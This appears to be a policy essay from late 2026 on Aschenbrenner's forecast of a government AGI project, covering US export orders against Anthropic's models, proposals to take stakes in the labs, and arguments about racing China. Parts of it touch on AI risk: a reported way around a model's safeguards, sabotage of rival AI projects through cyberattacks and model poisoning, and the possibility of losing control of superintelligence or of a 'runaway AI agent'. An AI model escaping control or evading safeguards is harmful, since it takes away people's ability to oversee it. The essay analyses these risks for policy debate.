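The release of Mythos Preview to selected companies in April revived talk of a government takeover. That month The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* described officials exploring options from closer oversight to nationalisation. By then Elon Musk and Altman were discussing nationalisation in public. People were therefore discussing Aschenbrenner's "obvious question", whether America needs an AGI Manhattan Project, at the start of his 2026/27 window.

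The government acted inconsistently in June. On the 2nd, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, until the companies lobbied against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary, concentrates on cyber abilities and relies on existing appropriations. The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

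Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to help industry protect its data centres and AI technology. This measure fits Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage best, although it falls far short of vetting every researcher.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had learned from a partner, reportedly Amazon, of a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the danger grave. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed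 only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Two weeks later the government restored access for selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

The episode suggests what working inside The Project would be like. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude the researchers who would fix its problems, and could make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad. Officials also reversed themselves twice in under three weeks over two models. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would be late and clumsy when it first began to take AGI seriously, but his safety argument needs it to have improved by the time of the intelligence explosion.

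OpenAI soon had similar trouble. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and launched the model widely only after officials approved in July. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on Lawfare in October, points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

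The left-leaning Center for American Progress has reason to distrust Trump, but the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also describes the June directive as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description.

The government now has some say over when a lab may release a model, but this is an odd confirmation of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He opens his chapter on The Project by dismissing licensing and safety standards as a "category error", because he thinks superintelligence will be a matter of national defence. The government also does not decide what a lab trains or how the lab uses the model before release. Labs use unreleased models for their own research, so an intelligence explosion could begin without any lab asking permission to release anything.

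Like users at home, allies lost access. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days under the export order. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, then led meetings around the G7 summit on widening access to advanced models. Chatham House describes talk there of a scheme for "trusted partners". Sharing American products with friendly countries could grow into a coalition, but the Quebec Agreement was about building the atomic bomb together, and no government has publicly proposed building AGI together.

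### Shares in the labs

During the same months, politicians began to argue about who should own the labs. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for some time. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund that would give Americans dividends, votes and board seats. Sacks objected that "nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we’re already sliding toward." Hours later Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading labs, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing".

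In July, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was proposing that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake. By autumn, Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026). In the same interview, he told TIME (2026) that regulation could put companies out of business and that America was "winning against the world by a lot".

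These proposals are mainly about money. Senator Sanders wants the public to share in the profits. Trump likes the return on the government's 10% stake in Intel, but that stake has not turned the company into a defence project. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go further, but their case also rests on the public interest, not on the threat of spies or China. A government could own half of every lab and still let the managers build superintelligence as they liked, and it could run The Project through contracts without owning any shares.

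### What would count as The Project

Deep government involvement isn't enough to confirm the forecast. By that standard, the export order of June 2026 would have confirmed it six months before the window opened, even though nobody in government was running an AGI effort. Aschenbrenner leaves room for this loose standard by accepting so many legal forms and by putting "voluntarily" in quotation marks, which would let him count almost any merger that officials had encouraged.

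A strict test, by contrast, could reject the forecast on a technicality. The prediction market question *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* requires, among other things, that at least 200 researchers move to a secure site. In January 2025 traders put the chance of a "yes" at 35%. The relocation condition comes from Aschenbrenner's own text, so it is fair to hold him to it. But if the government instead directed several guarded labs in different cities, it would be pedantic to say he had been wrong.

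His comparison with Boeing suggests a better test. When the Pentagon orders a bomber, it decides what the company builds, pays for it, controls which employees may work on it and decides who else may buy it. In 2026 the government controlled who could buy AI models, and for a few weeks it tried, crudely, to control which employees could work on them. It did not direct or fund the training of the leading models. Aschenbrenner will have been right if the government does both by the end of 2028, whatever the arrangement is called, and wrong if it has only a stricter licensing system and some shares.

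The whole forecast window falls within Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so his refusal to nationalise the labs matters. But he has changed his mind about AI policy before, and the contracting version of the project would not require him to reverse that refusal.

| Feature of The Project | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ask whether America needs an AGI Manhattan Project | The Commission recommended one in 2024; officials discussed nationalisation in 2026 | Present |
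| Leading labs merge "voluntarily" | They remain competitors, and the Pentagon has blacklisted one of them | Absent; not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions | The June order relies on existing funds | Absent; not yet due |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | No sign of it | Absent; not yet due |
| Intelligence agencies help secure the labs | Trump's June memorandum tells them to help industry | Partly present |
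| Government chain of command over superintelligence | Officials influence the release of models but not their training | Absent; not yet due |
| Coalition of democracies develops AI together | Talks about access for trusted partners, but no joint development | Absent; not yet due |

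## Keeping a lead over China: the argument, its critics and the record

Aschenbrenner wants The Project mainly because he thinks the United States must reach superintelligence well before China does. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, that China can build it too, and that no treaty between close rivals would hold. He concludes that the democracies need a large enough lead to proceed with some caution.

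### The Gulf War comparison

Situational Awareness attributes the American-led coalition's one-sided victory over Iraq in 1991 to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better night sights. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

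Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a country two or three years ahead would have a military lead of 20 to 30 years, comparable to the US-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down the other side's forces.

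Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't cover the hardest part of his claim, that the leader could disarm even a nuclear power. He argues that better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles would still get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy three cities. An American president would have to be almost certain that weapons never tried in a war would succeed at the first attempt.

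The coalition also fought with equipment it had spent years manufacturing, whereas a lead in AI research first produces designs. Aschenbrenner answers that automated factories would build the new weapons quickly. He may be right, but that is a separate forecast about robotics, and the advantage over a nuclear power depends heavily on it.

### How China could compete

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought people were dismissing China too early. Chinese factories could already make "7-nanometre" chips, the generation used in Nvidia's A100. Huawei's best AI chip cost about $17,000, while Nvidia's H100 was about three times as fast and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so China got a third to a half as much computing for its money. He thought China could accept this disadvantage. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than a fifth of Nvidia's price, and chips account for 50–60% of a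 data centre's cost, so tripling the manufacturing cost would raise the data centre's total cost by about a quarter at most. He admitted he didn't know how many of these chips China could make.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest training cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and over the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought American labs would still have better algorithms, an advantage perhaps equal to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times as large, unless China stole them. He doubted that practical know-how would protect the labs, because Chinese engineers could already run large training jobs and someone could explain the key algorithmic secrets in an hour-long call.

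By late 2026 China was competitive in models, with its best public releases some months behind the best American ones. The actual gap is probably larger, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He is not a neutral judge, but his remark is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that chips would not be the main constraint.

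The controls have gaps. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, and Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres abroad, which lets them train models without importing chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals. Smugglers have also taken restricted Nvidia chips to China, and American prosecutors have charged several people over it.

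### Why he expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner makes his case against a treaty in a footnote about the Cold War. If two countries have 5,000 nuclear warheads each and one secretly builds 100 more, very little changes, because the other can still retaliate with thousands. If both have disarmed completely and one secretly builds 100, it can dictate terms. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because it left both sides with thousands of warheads, whereas an agreement to have none would reward the first country to cheat. He adds that limits are fragile when technology is changing quickly, and points to the naval treaties after the First World War.

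Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable, like an agreement to have no nuclear warheads. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly starts a crash programme could win outright, and each side would fear that the other had already started.

This argument is good if breakout is both quick and hard to detect, but Aschenbrenner gives some reason to doubt that it would be hard to detect, since a cluster that needs 100 gigawatts is extremely hard to hide. Better algorithms might let a country cheat with far less power, and it could divert chips it already owns. Even then, the other side might well notice in time to respond, and an agreement that only slows cheating can be enough.

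### What a lead buys

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly so that the leader can stop. He imagines having to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure that the new systems are safe, and compares a lead of two years with one of two months. The arithmetic is simple if China keeps going at the same speed:

| American lead | After a six-month safety delay | After China steals the weights, with no delay |
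|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | About level |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | About level |

If the theft came first, the same delay would leave the United States almost six months behind, however large its original lead. This is why Aschenbrenner regards lab security as a safety measure.

Falling a few months behind would also matter more during an intelligence explosion. If AI research were running at ten times its old speed, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. A government facing such a lag would find it very hard to approve the delay.

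In 2026, the gap between public American and Chinese models is much closer to two months than to two years. If Aschenbrenner is right about the lead needed for safety, the United States probably doesn't have it. More computing power and better-kept secrets could still widen the gap, and he never said that the 2024 lead would be enough without them.

The plan also needs a president who is willing to give up some of the lead for safety, and that condition may be harder to meet. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president might act differently in a real emergency. But each month used for safety would also reduce the military advantage by a month, and officials who had won support for The Project by promising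 to beat China would find that hard to explain.

### The side that is losing

Aschenbrenner would offer China his settlement, including a promise of non-aggression, once the United States is clearly going to win. He expects Beijing to accept because it will have no better choice. He also wants to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the American effort. In a footnote, he concedes that everyone will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before anyone gains an irreversible lead.

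China would have the most reason to attack when it also had the most reason to negotiate. Its leaders would have to choose between accepting the American promise and hitting the data centres while Chinese missiles still worked. Once the missiles no longer worked, nobody could hold Washington to its promise. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because the United States would still have something to fear from breaking it, but China would then have less reason to accept that it had lost. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how to make the promise binding.

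Aschenbrenner also sees a danger in Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Analysts had already said China might be ready to invade by 2027, which is also his date for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

### Whether holding back could be the better bet

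In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's main premises but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would let one country disarm another, every nuclear power has a reason to stop its rivals from building it, if necessary with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

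They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the safety margin would be gone. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies would keep China from keeping up by stealing the work, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

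Katzke and Futerman also point out that an advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. Researchers would then also have the least time to work out how to control it. Aschenbrenner would probably agree, since he expects severe safety problems during the intelligence explosion. His remedy is an American lead, which Katzke and Futerman say would provoke an attack.

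They model the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a country can expect to score 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so even a fairly suspicious government should do it.

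The result depends on the score for racing while the rival doesn't, which is an assumption. If that score were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a number above 10, because he thinks a democratic winner with time to spare could make the world safe. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy.

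They give another example that is closer to how officials might reason. In it, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that regards the two outcomes as equally bad will build it. An agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change its mind, so the outcome depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That now looks doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence are commercial and use similar models to serve customers and to do AI research. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it much harder to establish what the chips were being used for.

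Critics of the essays' national framing can also point to another argument from Nathan Sears's thesis, that no nation survives the end of humanity, so a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation. Katzke and Futerman accept this but note that a government may still run the risk if it thinks defeat by a rival is more likely, as in the example above. Aschenbrenner would probably reply that an American lead protects everybody, because only a country that is well ahead can be careful without falling behind. But the lead protects other countries only if the American government uses it as he hopes, and those countries would have no say in that.

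### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats the threat of attack as a deterrent. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No country would try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They say they are analysing a deterrent that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they contrast it with "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly through superintelligence". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

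*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, but none involves one nuclear superpower sabotaging another. It also says that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

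The proposal conflicts most directly with Aschenbrenner's over security. He wants the labs secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. If his security programme succeeded, it could therefore remove the milder options and leave only missile threats. Weak security is also risky, because a spy who can disrupt a model can probably copy it too.

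Aschenbrenner would probably answer that sabotage only delays a rival. If a lead of months is decisive, a country might discover a rival's breakout too late to stop it, and would be tempted to strike first if it discovered it early. He treats attacks on data centres as one of the main dangers of the period, so he is unlikely to want peace to depend on them.

### Whether China is racing

Many critics reply that China is not trying to win a race to AGI. They say the government mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy and stop depending on American chips. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits that description, since it calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and sets no target for AGI. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals, but these don't amount to a state programme. DeepSeek says that it is pursuing AGI, and in September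 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate aim.

The chip trade gives the critics some support. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected the contest to be over by 2028 would surely take every good chip it could get. Few orders would make more sense if China were planning for the 2030s, when it might accept slower models now in return for independence later. The evidence is only suggestive, since rented and smuggled chips could make up for some of the missing orders.

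Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up", so his argument could still be right even if China isn't racing in 2026. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. The full Chinese effort he warned about has not appeared in public, but his forecast doesn't place it this early. The critics' argument only requires that China isn't racing now. In that case, an openly announced American project might persuade it to start, and waiting is less dangerous than he suggests.

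### Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. They agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, as part of the regular trade negotiations, officials held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the first such dialogue.

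At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". The name is therefore no evidence that either leader expects superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

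It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. The next exchange was due in November according to the Chinese statement, and by November according to the American one. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that the exchange might just be the next meeting of the two presidents. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue.

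In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, although Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control the technology. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

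Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument than the others are. Katzke and Futerman think much of superintelligence's military value would come from acting on its own, so a country that kept the promise would give up part of the advantage. But neither government has explained how it would check that the other was keeping the promise.

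The competition continued around the talks. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting and just after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. The agreement is a small step towards the coalition Aschenbrenner wants, though it concerns trade and not a joint AGI project. Asked about the agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

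None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty would collapse. He was writing about limits on developing superintelligence, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow that development. There is therefore no limit yet for either country to break out of. Washington and Moscow likewise set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building warheads for decades. The lack of a treaty doesn't confirm his view either, because the two governments have not tried and failed to agree on verified limits. Testing his view would require a cap on something inspectors could measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, and enough time to see whether anyone cheated.

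The talks could still reduce the danger of a first strike. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. A prompt warning might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, and neither would have to give up any lead to send one. But by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
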